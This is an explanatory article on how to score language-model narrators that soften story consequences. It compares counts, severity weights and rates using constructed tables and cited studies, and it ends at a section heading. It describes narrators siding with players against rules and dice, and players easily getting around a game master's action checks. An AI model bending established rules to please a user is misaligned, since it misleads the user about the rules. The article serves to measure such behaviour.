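# Counting, weighting and normalizing: how to score a language model's softening of story consequences

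## What is consequence softening, and what should a score of it capture?

Consequence softening is the tendency of language models that run interactive stories to deliver milder consequences than the rules, the dice or the established facts of the story call for. In these stories, a person types what a character does, and the model, called the narrator, describes the world and decides what follows, much as a human game master does in Dungeons & Dragons. A tester can measure how strongly a narrator softens consequences by counting the times it spares the character, weighting each of those times by how bad the averted harm was, or dividing the count by the number of times harm was due. No published study appears to compare these three scores on role-play transcripts, so the case for any of them relies on work in related fields, arithmetic and constructed examples.

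A courier crossing the mountains comes to a chasm that the narrator has described as thirty metres deep with sheer sides. The player types that the courier jumps. The game's rules require a 12 or better on a twenty-sided die, and a character who rolls lower falls to the bottom and dies. The player rolls a 4. The narrator writes that the courier's fingers slip off the far edge, but a mossy ledge just below breaks the fall. The courier climbs out with a bruised shoulder.

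A consequential moment is when a harmful consequence is due and the narrator can deliver it or soften it, as happens right after the roll. The ledge is a rescue, meaning that something in the story prevents the harm. It would have been a retry if the narrator had let the courier totter on the brink, step back and jump again, though no rule allowed a second roll. Warranted severity is how bad the due consequence was, and delivered severity is how bad the narrated consequence was, both on the same stated scale. On a scale where 0 is no harm, 1 is a bruise and 4 is death, the courier's fall has a warranted severity of 4 and a delivered severity of 1.

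Whether a rescue or retry counts as softening depends on what was settled before the roll. If the narrator had mentioned the ledge while describing the chasm, or if the player had held a luck point that allows a second roll, the courier would have survived fairly. A narrator can also soften the fall by having the courier hit the bottom and limp off with a sprained ankle, which a count of rescues and retries misses. Deciding whether the leap needed a roll is also a ruling, of the kind that *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests.

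### Evidence that narrators soften

Latitude makes AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model narrates the story. In its notes to AI Dungeon's *Wayfarer-12B*, the company reports hearing "over and over" from players that modern models are "too nice, never letting them fail or die". It blames alignment training, in which developers use human ratings to make a model helpful and harmless. Latitude says this training has steered most models away from darkness, violence and conflict, and so away from the opposition that a game needs.

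To counter this softening, Latitude built a narrator model called Wayfarer. Latitude first generated adventures by having one model narrate and another play, using scenarios that AI Dungeon had already published and five types of player for each. Neither model had access to the other's underlying logic, so the player model could surprise the narrator. Each run lasted for 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or until the main character died. Latitude then trained Wayfarer on equal parts of these adventures and other role-play. Characters in Wayfarer's stories often fail, and they have no "plot armor", the fan term for the protection a character enjoys only because the story needs that character alive. The model-hosting page Featherless' *Wayfarer 12B* (2025) dates the release to 3 January 2025, and Featherless' *Wayfarer 2 12B* describes a successor with higher stakes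 and frequent character death.

This testimony comes from role-play itself, but it is imprecise. Latitude doesn't report the number of complaints or the rate of rescues before and after the training, and it had a product to promote. The role-playing platform it launched in April 2026 is probably better evidence. The platform uses a separate, deterministic program to enforce the rules and track each character's health, so the model cannot improvise an injury away. Latitude explains in its press release, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*, that most AI systems "default to agreeable improvisation". That is marketing too, but the company is unlikely to have built such a program if its players had never run into the problem.

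Researchers who build automated game masters describe something close to consequence softening. Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2025) find that models tend to satisfy the player's expectations even when that means changing the fictional world for no good reason, so in *PAYADOR* they tie the model to a structured record of that world. In their example, an AI Dungeon session from April 2024, a player whose character carries a pistol and a police badge reaches for a bazooka, and the narrator correctly replies that there isn't one. When the player insists and names a pocket of the bag, the bazooka is there. This is not a rescue, because no harm was due at that point, but it could easily have the same cause as a ledge that appears when the character needs one.

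*CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) uses the general name for that cause, sycophancy, which it defines as a preference for siding with the user over the truth or over rules fixed in advance. In its game master, a second model checks each action before the narrator sees it. Six of the nine experienced players who tried the system rated the checks as easy or fairly easy to get around. The group was small, and the system used small models from 2024.

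*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) found that, under deliberate pressure from players, state-of-the-art narrators still contradict facts that the system explicitly tracks. Narrators' departures from what was settled are not always lenient, however. In a scene based on the film *Predator*, the player sets a ship's self-destruct sequence and activates the escape pod, and the narrator stalls both without giving a reason, which does not help the player. A score of softening should therefore count only the departures that make a due harm milder.

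The actual measurements of positivity come from finished stories, which have no player and no dice. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared about 1,000 science-fiction stories by four models with 168 by human writers. They split each story into short passages, used a classifier to label each passage positive or negative in tone, and marked each pair of characters who appeared together as friendly (+1) or hostile (−1) based on the tone of their shared passages. The average over all pairs was −0.061 for the human stories and ranged from 0.235 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.659 (GPT-4o) for the models.

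That gap is wide, but some of it may come from the choice of human stories. The study took them from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and older science fiction may have contained more conflict. The finding is consistent with *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), which found happier story arcs and fewer setbacks in model-written stories than in human ones. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and 61,608 stories in all. It found that 47% of model-written stories resolve through a character's inner understanding or acceptance, against 27% of human ones. The protagonist's own choices drive the resolution in 69% of the model-written stories and 46% of the human ones.

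These figures are some evidence that a model will lean towards kindness when it narrates a game, but they don't measure how often it will overrule the dice to soften an outcome. A warm story softens nothing if nobody in it was ever in danger, and a story that ends in acceptance can still include a terrible loss.

### Three things "soft" can mean

The courier's player might complain that the game was too soft for any of three reasons. The narrator may have staged little danger, providing a bridge and good weather so that the courier never had to jump. The danger may have been mild, such as a shallow ditch where a failed leap would only get the courier's boots wet. Or the narrator may have staged a thirty-metre drop and called for a roll, but not imposed the consequences when the roll failed.

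Only the failure to follow through is consequence softening as defined above. Players have reason to mind all three, and everyday words like "nice" or "positivity" don't distinguish them, but they can vary separately, and written fiction gives some evidence that they do. In Russell and colleagues' comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the bleakest settings of any source, with 88% of its stories tagged bleak and oppressive, but also the tidiest endings, so a grim setting evidently doesn't guarantee a grim outcome. In stories by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, events escalated less than in any other source, which looks more like mild danger than like danger withdrawn. However, a tidy ending isn't necessarily a merciful one, and neither measure deals directly with harm.

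Models can also soften danger by making antagonists less threatening. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had models play 800 characters from four moral levels and scored how faithfully each performance matched the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the sharpest drop between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Models often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression. Because the score measures fidelity, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the villain was harmless. Still, a villain who is written as a schemer but never schemes puts the player at less risk, even if the story contains no rescue.

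The closest thing to a measure of follow-through in fiction research is a measure of tension. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stopped at each sentence of a story, had a model guess the ending 100 times, and used the share of wrong guesses as the tension at that point. After a local peak, stories from *The New Yorker* kept 52% of the tension on average, while stories by ten top-ranked models kept 23%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models resolve the questions they raise almost immediately. The ledge below the chasm is a small example of this pattern. However, the method measures how guessable an ending is, so a story in which everyone sees the hero's death coming would also score low.

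The same study shows that a general quality rating can be high without measuring the trait of interest. On a widely used rubric for creative writing, three leading models scored between 82 and 84 out of 100 and the *New Yorker* stories scored 78.6, but none of the rubric's 22 criteria directly measured tension.

Rescues and retries have a blind spot of their own, which a constructed comparison makes plain. Three narrators each run a hundred turns of the courier's journey:

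- One fills the hundred turns with inns and good weather. No harm is ever due, and there are no rescues.
- Another puts thirty ditches in the courier's way and delivers a wet boot after every failed leap. There are no rescues here either.
- The last stages twenty lethal falls and supplies a ledge for fifteen of them.

A player who had asked for a deadly mountain crossing could fairly call all three journeys soft. Only the journey with the lethal falls has rescues and retries, because a narrator can withhold a consequence only when one is due.

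Warranted severity does not close this gap, because it depends on the established facts, and in open-ended play the narrator establishes most of them. A narrator that describes a ditch instead of a ravine has lowered the warranted severity before the player rolls the dice. If the player then falls in and gets a wet boot, the harm matches the warranted severity and is recorded as delivered in full.

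So a tester has to say which kind of softness they are testing, and measure the others separately if they matter. They can report the amount of danger as consequential moments per hundred turns, and its gravity as the average warranted severity of those moments. Scores built on softened moments then measure only follow-through, so a tester who publishes only such a score overclaims by calling it a measure of how soft the narrator is.

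### When the player wants a gentle story

Softening is not always a fault, because players' tastes differ. AI Dungeon's guide *AI Models and their Differences* recommends the model Wayfarer for injury, high stakes and harsh consequences, and Hearthfire for quiet scenes such as rain on a bookshop window or an hour spent running an imaginary coffee shop. Tastes also vary among young users of the chatbot service Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that they frequently mention "comfort bots", which are characters designed for emotional support, and also "angsty" play built on dark or painful themes.

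Whether a player's wishes should affect the score depends on when the player states them. If the player asks at the outset for a story in which nobody gets badly hurt, that request is one of the rules. A fall into the chasm should then cause only a bruise, and a narrator that describes one has softened nothing. But if the player chose deadly rules, grew fond of the courier and begged for mercy after the die had landed, the courier should still die under those rules. If the narrator saves the courier with the ledge, the score should count that as softening, even if the player is delighted.

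The score describes a tendency. Whether that tendency is unwelcome depends on what the player wanted or the rules required, and the tester should record this beside the score instead of adjusting the score for it. Otherwise, two narrators with the same tendency could get different scores because one had more forgiving players.

A low score also doesn't mean that a story is good. AI Dungeon advises players who want less conflict from the small Wayfarer model to delete the words "dungeon master" from their instructions and add terms such as "slice of life" or "nonviolent", but warns that this does not always work. If a player marks a game as nonviolent and it turns bloody anyway, it may contain no softening and therefore score zero, even though the player has good reason to complain.

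## How are the three scores computed, and why do they disagree?

All three scores use the same record of play. A judge, the person or language model that codes a transcript, marks every consequential moment and notes how bad the due harm and the narrated harm were. The scores differ only in their arithmetic, but that is enough to make a different narrator the softest under each one.

### The formulas

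Let *n* be the number of consequential moments in a stretch of play, and *k* the number of those the narrator softened. Let *r* be the number of rescues and *t* the number of retries. For the *i*-th moment, *w*ᵢ is the warranted severity and *d*ᵢ the delivered severity. The sign Σ means "add up".

- Raw count = *r* + *t*
- Severity-weighted score = Σ(*w*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ), added up over the *k* softened moments
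- Softening rate = *k* ÷ *n*
- Share of severity averted = severity-weighted score ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ, where the sum below the line covers all *n* moments

The share combines the other two ideas, since it both weights and normalizes.

Suppose that three harms were due in the courier's session: the fatal fall, worth 4 on the scale from 0 to 4, a dog bite worth 2 and a bruise worth 1. The narrator delivered the bite and the bruise in full but reduced the fall to a bruised shoulder, also worth 1. The raw count is 1 and the severity-weighted score is 4 − 1 = 3. The softening rate is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, and the share of severity averted is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. If the courier had escaped the fall unhurt, the weighted score would have been 4 and the share 57%. The count and the rate would have stayed the same, because they depend only on whether the narrator softened a harm, not how much.

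The weighted sum leaves out moments when the narrator was harsher than the rules. If it included them, killing a character over a minor injury could cancel out an earlier rescue, and the narrator would appear to have followed the rules after breaking them twice. The raw count can be lower than *k* because the rate also includes softened moments without a rescue or a retry, such as the fall that ends in a sprained ankle.

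Dividing by opportunities is established practice in medicine. *Drug administration errors in Latin America*, a systematic review, divides the errors observed in its studies by the "Total Opportunity of Error", which is all the doses staff gave, rightly or wrongly, plus those they omitted. Like an omitted dose, a softened harm should have occurred and didn't, so it still belongs in *n*. A tester who divided by delivered harms alone would get too high a rate for most narrators, and would be dividing by zero for a narrator that softened everything.

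Translation researchers already combine weights with a denominator, in their case the length of the text. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark errors in translations between English and Arabic dialects. A minor error counts as 1 point, a major error as 5 and a critical error as 25. The researchers divide the total by the number of words, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 100. A single critical error in a twenty-word sentence would make the score negative, so they set a floor at zero. The share of severity averted needs no such limit, because a narrator cannot avert more harm than was due.

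Length would also be the wrong denominator for softening. Dividing by turns corrects for differences in session length, but two narrators can include very different amounts of danger in the same number of turns. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) tried four denominators for its translation penalties, and the gains it reports kept the same direction for all three models. But all four measured the amount of text, in words, segments or characters, so their agreement isn't evidence that a tester could replace turns with consequential moments and get the same ranking.

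### Five narrators, 200 turns each

In this constructed example, a minor harm has a weight of 1, a serious one 5 and a fatal one 25, the weights Magdy and colleagues use for translation errors. To keep the sums simple, a softened moment delivers no harm and every other harm occurs in full. Each softened moment contains exactly one rescue or one retry, so the raw count equals *k*.

| Narrator | Harms due (minor / serious / fatal) | Harms softened (minor / serious / fatal) | Raw count | Severity-weighted score | Softening rate | Share of severity averted |
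|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 14 / 6 | 4 / 3 / 1 | 8 | 44 | 20% | 18.3% |
| B | 10 / 6 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 4 | 100 | 20% | 71.4% |
| C | 4 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 3 | 7 | 60% | 77.8% |
| D | 48 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 51.0% |
| E | 5 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In B's row, for example, the due harms add up to 10 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 25 = 140 points over 20 moments. B softened the four fatal moments, which are worth 100 points, so its rate is 4 ÷ 20 and its share is 100 ÷ 140.

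In A's brutal game, 32 of the 40 due harms happen, and five of those are fatal. In B's game, characters get bruised and break bones, but nobody dies. C stages five modest dangers and calls off three. D delivers 48 scrapes but steps in both times a character is about to die. E delivers five scrapes and stages nothing worse, so its four zeros are weak evidence that it is strict.

A is the softest of the five by raw count, B by severity-weighted score, and C by softening rate. C also has the highest share of severity averted, and B is a close second.

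### Where the disagreements come from

In this example, the severity-weighted score is a product of three factors:

severity-weighted score = *n* × (*k* ÷ *n*) × average severity of the softened harms

For A this gives 40 × 20% × 5.5 = 44, and for B it gives 20 × 20% × 25 = 100. The three factors are the number of harms that came due, the share of them the narrator softened, and the average severity of the softened harms. The raw count multiplies only the first two, and the softening rate is the second alone. Two narrators can therefore rank in a different order on two scores when they differ in a factor that only one of the scores includes.

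A leads on the raw count because it has more opportunities to soften harm. A and B both soften 20% of due harms, but A stages twice as many, so A's player meets eight softenings and B's player meets four. Someone looking into complaints about convenient ledges and second chances may want the raw count, because it measures how many softenings a player met, but it is a poor guide to how often the narrator softens a harm that is due.

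*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in US crash reports for automated vehicles. A system that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so a raw count mixes how safely it drives with how much. An analysis of Waymo's driverless cars improved on this by reporting crashes relative to the 7.14 million miles driven. But Lin and colleagues warn that adjusting for mileage doesn't make two fleets comparable if they drive on different roads. Counting consequential moments has a similar limitation, because *n* is 20 for both twenty ditches and twenty ravines, even though ravines are more dangerous.

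The severity-weighted score measures how much harm the narrator averted. B's four softenings score more than twice as high as A's eight, because all of B's averted fatal outcomes and only one of A's did. D also scores higher than A, with only two softenings.

Real data from medicine show the same kind of reversal. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* covers 180 drug administrations and reports the average severity of each type of error. Errors reached the patient in 52 of them. Staff prepared the wrong dose ten times, with an average severity of 2.8, and prescribed the wrong dose eight times, with an average severity of 5.1. Preparation is the bigger problem by count, but multiplying each count by its average severity puts prescription ahead, at about 41 points to 28.

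The weighted score is still a total, so a narrator whose story contains little danger cannot score high on it. C's 7 looks close to E's 0, although C averted 7 of the 9 points of harm due in its game.

The softening rate corrects for this by estimating how likely the narrator was to soften a harm that was due. C softened three in five, far more than any other narrator. But the rate counts all due harms equally, so A and B tie at 20% even though most of A's fatal consequences took effect and none of B's did.

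Language models that answer factual questions can tie in the same way. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the answers of 21 models for severity, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but DeepSeek's errors were more often severe. Wang fitted curves to the upper end of the scale. On these curves, the number of errors at or above a given severity falls by a factor of about 13 with each extra point for Ministral, but only about 4.5 for DeepSeek. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different curves when the scores were based on human ratings, and 31 did when only models judged the answers. The number of such ties therefore depends partly on who does the scoring.

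D is a more extreme case than B. Scrapes made up 48 of its 50 moments, so its 4% rate, which makes it look almost faithful to the rules, mostly reflects how it handles scrapes. For fatal moments alone, the rate is 17% for A and 100% for both B and D, although B had only four fatal moments and D only two.

The share of severity averted tells the tester what portion of the due harm the narrator held back. In this example it can be written as the softening rate with a correction for gravity:

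share of severity averted = softening rate × (average severity of the softened harms ÷ average severity of all due harms)

A's softened harms averaged 5.5 and its due harms 6, so the correction is slight and the share is 18.3%. D's softened harms averaged 25 and its due harms 1.96, so the correction multiplies its 4% by almost 13.

If a narrator softens slight and grave harms equally readily, the weights have no effect and the share equals the rate. *Rethinking Accuracy* (2026) describes a weighted score for dataset errors that behaves the same way. When a test dataset has equal rates of missing values and outliers, doubling the weight of either leaves the score unchanged. A's softening rates are nearly equal, at 20% for minor harms, 21% for serious ones and 17% for fatal ones. A share well above the rate, as with B and D, means that the narrator softens the worst harms at a higher rate than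 the others.

However, C's first place on the share depends heavily on its one serious harm, which accounts for 5 of the 9 points that came due. If C had delivered that harm, its share would have fallen from 77.8% to 22.2%, and its rate from 60% to 40%.

Rankings also change with the scoring rule in real evaluations. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) scored twelve models' answers to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation in several ways. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last when an answer had to match the reference text, but tied for first when either a match or a model judge's approval was enough. Pall argues that matching and judging "answer different questions", but the two methods also differ on which answers are correct. By contrast, the three scores for the five narrators all use the same coding of the same moments, so more careful judging would not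 make them agree.

### When no harm was due

If a narrator stages only inns and good weather, no harms come due and *n* is 0. The raw count and the severity-weighted score are both 0, but the softening rate and the share of severity averted are 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A tester who records a rate of 0% is claiming that the narrator delivered the harms that were due, but the tester has not seen how it handles a harm that is due.

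Role-play researchers sometimes write harmless scenes on purpose. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* pairs routine scenes that carry no risk with scenes that require a roll because the action is uncertain and failure has a meaningful consequence. A transcript of only the routine scenes could show whether a narrator calls for needless rolls, but it couldn't be used to calculate a softening rate, because those scenes have no harmful consequences to soften.

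Public health agencies avoid drawing conclusions from results like this. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compares hospitals by dividing the infections they report by the number predicted from national data. CDC's *The NHSN Standardized Infection Ratio (SIR)* (2016) states that the agency doesn't calculate the ratio when the predicted number is below 1.0, because such ratios are imprecise and typically extreme. NCDHHS, North Carolina's health department, applies the same threshold. In 2025, one hospital's intensive care units had no urinary infections from catheters and its ordinary wards had two. Fewer than one was predicted in each case, so the department reported "No Conclusion" for both.

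Even when a rate is defined, it can come out as zero by luck. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which studies how models behave when their tools seldom fail, calls this an "Empty-Tail Artifact". At the three lowest failure rates in its main experiment, none of the 90 test conditions produced a failure, because there were too few trials. On a graph, that looks the same as an effect that has disappeared. Role-play samples can easily be just as small. If a narrator softens one due harm in five, and each moment is independent, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five moments will show no softening.

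A tester with several sessions from one narrator should therefore total the softened moments and the due harms across all sessions before dividing. Suppose five sessions have ten due harms each, the narrator softens four in each session, and another five sessions have no due harms. If a spreadsheet fills in 0% for the empty sessions, the average rate is 20%. Adding up first gives 20 softened moments out of 50, or 40%, because the empty sessions add nothing to either total. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* pools its penalties this way, dividing their sum across all pages by the total number of words.

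Pooling also limits the influence of sessions with few due harms. If a narrator softens the only due harm in one session and one of nineteen in another, the average of the two rates is 53%, but the pooled rate is 10%.

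## What does a raw count of rescues and retries measure?

A raw count records how many rescues and unearned second chances a player received in a stretch of play. It takes the least work to produce of the three scores because the judge only decides whether each event was a rescue or retry. The judge doesn't have to rate the severity of harms or list the ones that the narrator delivered in full.

### The case for counting

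Model judges tend to agree with people more on yes-or-no questions than on graded ones. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had three language models grade AI-written research reports against criteria set by experts, and compared their verdicts with those of nine human annotators. When the judges could only mark a criterion as met or not met, agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. When they could also answer "partially satisfied", it fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of that drop is unsurprising, because a third option creates more ways to disagree.

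*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) also found lower agreement on graded labels, in a study of search results. But models that had only two options overrated results more than models that gave grades, once the researchers had collapsed those grades into two categories. If role-play judges behave the same way, a judge with only two options may report some rescues that a person would reject.

A game designer can also relate a count to play without learning a scale, since eight softenings in 200 turns means one every 25 turns on average. But a count cannot confirm the complaint, reported by Latitude, that models "never" let players fail or die, because it leaves out the failures and deaths that did happen.

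The judge should list the events, and a program should count them. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. Among the models whose limit they could locate, the median limit for exact counting was 50 items and the highest was 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median. Rescues are not identical, so a judge may count them more accurately, but listing each event with a turn number and a quotation takes little effort and lets someone else check the entries.

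A low count can also mean that the judge didn't read the whole transcript. *Stan* (2026), which describes a course assistant that draws on 35 lecture transcripts, reports that a small model analyzed only roughly the first 15% of each lecture because default settings had cut off the rest. Its output still looked well formed, and the only outward clue was that each analysis took two seconds instead of sixty. In a test of softening, the same fault would make a lenient narrator look strict.

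### One rescue or three?

Suppose the courier misses the far edge of the chasm on turn 41 and lands on a ledge. On turn 42 the ledge crumbles and the courier grabs a root, and on turn 43 a shepherd lowers a rope. A judge would count three rescues if coding each turn separately, but only one if coding the whole scene. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), a guide to finding mistakes in computer-generated text, calls the choice of unit the major challenge in marking errors and says the right unit may depend on the task.

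Choosing whether to count harms or turns can reverse a ranking. Suppose one narrator softens six harms in one turn each, and a slower narrator softens three harms over three turns each. The first narrator leads by six to three in harms softened, but the slower one leads by nine to six in turns spent softening them.

Model judges can make this mistake even when they aren't told to count turns. In one lecture, the model behind *Stan* logged the same confusion about interpolating from tables 28 times in a row. It identified the topic correctly but apparently treated each stretch of the transcript as a new case.

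Researchers who study chronic lung disease face a similar problem, because a patient's symptoms can worsen several times during one flare-up. *Misspecification of at‐risk periods and distributional assumptions in estimating COPD exacerbation rates* (Law, Sweeting and colleagues, 2016) treats everything from onset to recovery as one episode and recommends that trials define in advance when an episode begins and ends. Others count a new episode only after a minimum gap. *Circulating testosterone levels and health outcomes in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* required 7 days since the end of the previous episode in one group of patients and 14 days between hospital stays in the other.

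In role-play, the harm that is due is a better unit for counting than a minimum gap, since a character can fall off a cliff on one turn and meet a wolf on the next. A softening lasts until the character is out of that danger, and another begins only when a new roll, action or event makes another harm due. The ledge, the root and the rope are one rescue, because all three spare the courier the fall that was due after a single failed roll. If the courier must then roll to climb the rope and fails, and the shepherd grabs the courier's wrist, that is another rescue. By the same rule, a courier who fails the jump twice and lands safely on the third try has had two retries, because the narrator set aside two failed rolls.

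Two judges should code the same sample of transcripts, and the tester should compare their lists as well as their totals, because both could report eight rescues and have only four in common. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes gamma, an agreement measure for tasks in which annotators decide how many units there are and where each one lies. It finds the best alignment between the annotators' units, accounts for differences in position and label, and corrects for chance agreement. Gamma has no standard scale for what counts as a good score, so it is more useful for comparing two drafts of the coding instructions than for setting a pass mark.

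### Second chances that the rules allow

In the horror game Call of Cthulhu, a player who fails a skill roll can sometimes "push" it, which means rolling again at higher stakes. *Skill Rolls and Difficulty Levels*, from the game's publisher, Chaosium, requires the player to justify the new attempt by something the character does. If the second roll fails too, the game master, called the Keeper, can inflict a dire consequence. The Keeper may hint at that consequence beforehand, and the player can then decide whether to take the risk.

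In the publisher's example, a character with a strength of 60 tries to lever open the stone door of a crypt. The task is hard, so the player needs 30 or less on a hundred-sided die, but rolls 43. The player asks to push the roll by having the character use a spade. The Keeper agrees, but warns that if this roll fails, "something" may hear the noise and come for the character's blood.

The rules allow the second roll and the player accepts a worse risk in return, so the roll itself isn't softening. With one roll, the player has a 30% chance of opening the door. Being willing to push raises that to 51% (1 − 0.7²), but in the other 49% of cases the door stays shut and the Keeper can send the creature. If a narrator grants the second roll and then ignores the threat, the player gets the better odds without the added risk. That is softening, but it won't be included in a count of rescues and retries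 unless something in the story turns the creature away.

A repeated roll is a retry when the rules don't allow it. Under the Call of Cthulhu rules, that would include a second roll with no new action to justify it, or a third roll in place of the dire consequence. Chaosium's *Combat* also rules out pushing an attack, and tells the player to "simply make another attack next round". That later attack is not a retry, because the opponents get their own turns before it. A judge therefore needs the rulebook as well as the transcript. Without a rulebook, the judge has to rely on the story. For example, a thief in an empty house can keep trying a lock unless the narrator has established that the pick will snap at the first failure.

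Each retry or rescue adds 1 to the count, though some can help much more than others. The courier needs a 12 or better on a twenty-sided die, so the jump is fatal 55% of the time. One unauthorized second jump cuts the risk of death to about 30% (0.55²), while a narrator that always supplies a ledge cuts it to zero.

### Harms that the narrator puts off

A narrator can also soften a harm by stalling until the player finds a way out. The *Predator* scene in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* shows how a stall can work. The player activates the self-destruct sequence "immediately", with a 60-second timer, but in the narrator's reply the sequence "halts, awaiting final confirmation".

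That stall didn't help the player, but a narrator could use the same device to spare a character. Suppose the narrator has said that a lever brings down the ceiling, and the courier pulls it. The narrator then writes that the lever catches halfway and asks whether the courier really wants to do this. That is a retry, because the player can take back an action after committing to it. If the narrator had asked before the player committed, the question would have been a fair warning, like the Keeper's before a pushed roll.

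Some delays involve neither a rescue nor a retry, such as a one-minute fuse that is still burning after ten minutes of story time. The judge can note when the harm should arrive and check whether it does. A harm that arrives late but in full belongs in a separate list of delays. If the deadline passes and the harm never comes, the narrator has softened the consequence, and the tester should report the case beside the raw count. If the transcript ends before the deadline, the outcome is unknown, so the tester should count the case as neither a delay nor a softening.

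*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* can't be used to count such softenings. Its automated auditors check for replies that contradict established facts, break the plot's fixed rules or disregard the player's action. They don't assess how severe a consequence should have been, and a run stops at the first confirmed conflict, so the results don't show how often a narrator repeats a habit. The narrator's instructions also make advancing the plot the "single highest priority" of each turn, ahead of carrying out the player's action. The ship's self-destruct sequence may have stalled because of those instructions rather than the model's tendency to soften consequences.

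### Long sessions and early deaths

Even a perfectly coded count tends to be higher in a longer session, because more harms come due. If narrator A's session in the five-narrator table had run for 400 turns instead of 200, it would have had about 80 consequential moments instead of 40. At the same rate of softening, narrator A would have softened about 16 of them instead of 8.

The player affects session length too. When *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* tested GPT-4o mini as the narrator, runs lasted 22 turns on average with a player who tried to break the story and 46 with a cooperative one. A count per session could therefore double just because the player was more cooperative.

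Death also cuts sessions short. AI Dungeon's training simulations for Wayfarer ended early if the main character died, and the game master built by Berlaimont and colleagues ends the game when the players defeat the final boss or their characters die. Under rules like these, a narrator that lets the character die in a fall on turn 15 has no later turns to soften, while one that saves the character with a ledge can make several more rescues.

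In a constructed example, a lethal harm is due every 10 turns, and a session ends at the first death or after 100 turns. If the narrator softens each lethal harm with probability *s*, the expected count per session is *s* + *s*² + … + *s*¹⁰. A narrator that softens 40% of lethal harms averages 0.67 softenings in sessions of 16.7 turns, and one that softens 80% averages 3.57 in sessions of 44.6 turns. The second narrator is twice as likely to soften a harm, but its count per session is more than five times as high. Dividing total softenings by total turns gives 4 and 8 per 100 turns, which matches the twofold difference in probability.

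Medical statisticians make the same correction. *The estimands framework* points out that covid-19 patients who die may spend fewer days on a ventilator, so a simple count of days can make death look like a good outcome. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* (Duoerkongjiang, Zapf and colleagues, 2026) describes a "while-alive" rate, which relates repeated events such as hospital stays to the time patients are alive. Without this adjustment, a treatment that keeps people alive longer could appear harmful because they have more time in which to be hospitalized.

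Law and colleagues go further and exclude the time a patient spends recovering, because a new flare-up cannot begin until the old one ends. A patient who has two month-long flare-ups in a year is then at risk for only ten months, which gives a rate of 2.4 per year at risk instead of 2. Excluding the turns a rescue takes would be harder to justify, since a wolf can attack while the courier is still on the rope.

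The rate per 100 turns also has a weakness when narrators soften different kinds of harm. In another constructed example, narrators F and G each run five sessions of up to 100 turns each. F spares characters minor injuries but lets the first lethal harm kill them. G lets the minor injuries happen but rescues characters from every lethal harm, so all its sessions reach the limit.

| Narrator | Total turns | Rescues and retries | Per session | Per 100 turns |
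|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 150 | 12 | 2.4 | 8 |
| G | 500 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

G is softer per session, but F is softer per 100 turns. A player who wants death to be possible would surely call G the softer narrator, so for that player the rate per 100 turns ranks the two in the wrong order. A tester who publishes either figure should also report the total number of turns and the number of deaths. Where the game allows it, the tester can also start a new character after each death and continue to turn 100. The two figures would then rank the narrators in the same order, though neither would show that F softened minor consequences and G softened lethal ones.

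### When a count is enough

A count is enough to rank narrators when they all face the same moments and the harms are about equally severe. The 22 models in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* nearly meet the first condition because they all judged the same prewritten actions, apart from a few refusals. When the moments are identical, every narrator has the same *n*, so the count and the softening rate produce the same ranking. If each softening also averts the same amount of harm, the severity-weighted score is the count multiplied by a constant.

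When harms differ slightly in severity, a raw count can misrank narrators only if their counts are close. Suppose every harm is worth between 4 and 5 points and a softening averts all of it. A narrator with six softenings averts at least 24 points and one with four averts at most 20, so the count ranks them correctly. But a narrator with five could avert 25 points while one with six averts only 24.

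Each lethal moment needs its own scene, with the character alive at the start. If a tester puts ten lethal moments into one continuous story, a narrator that kills the character at the third never reaches the other seven. The judge must also count the moments that the narrator softens without a rescue or a retry, which the raw count leaves out.

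## How should severity be judged, and how much do the weights decide?

To score a softened consequence by severity, a judge has to infer the harm that the narrator left out. An annotator who finds a wrong word in a translation can look at it while deciding how serious the error is. When a ledge breaks the courier's fall, however, the transcript shows only a bruised shoulder, and the judge has to infer the death that should have followed. The judge then has to assign that death a weight, and the choice of weights can determine which narrator appears softest.

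### Inferring the averted harm

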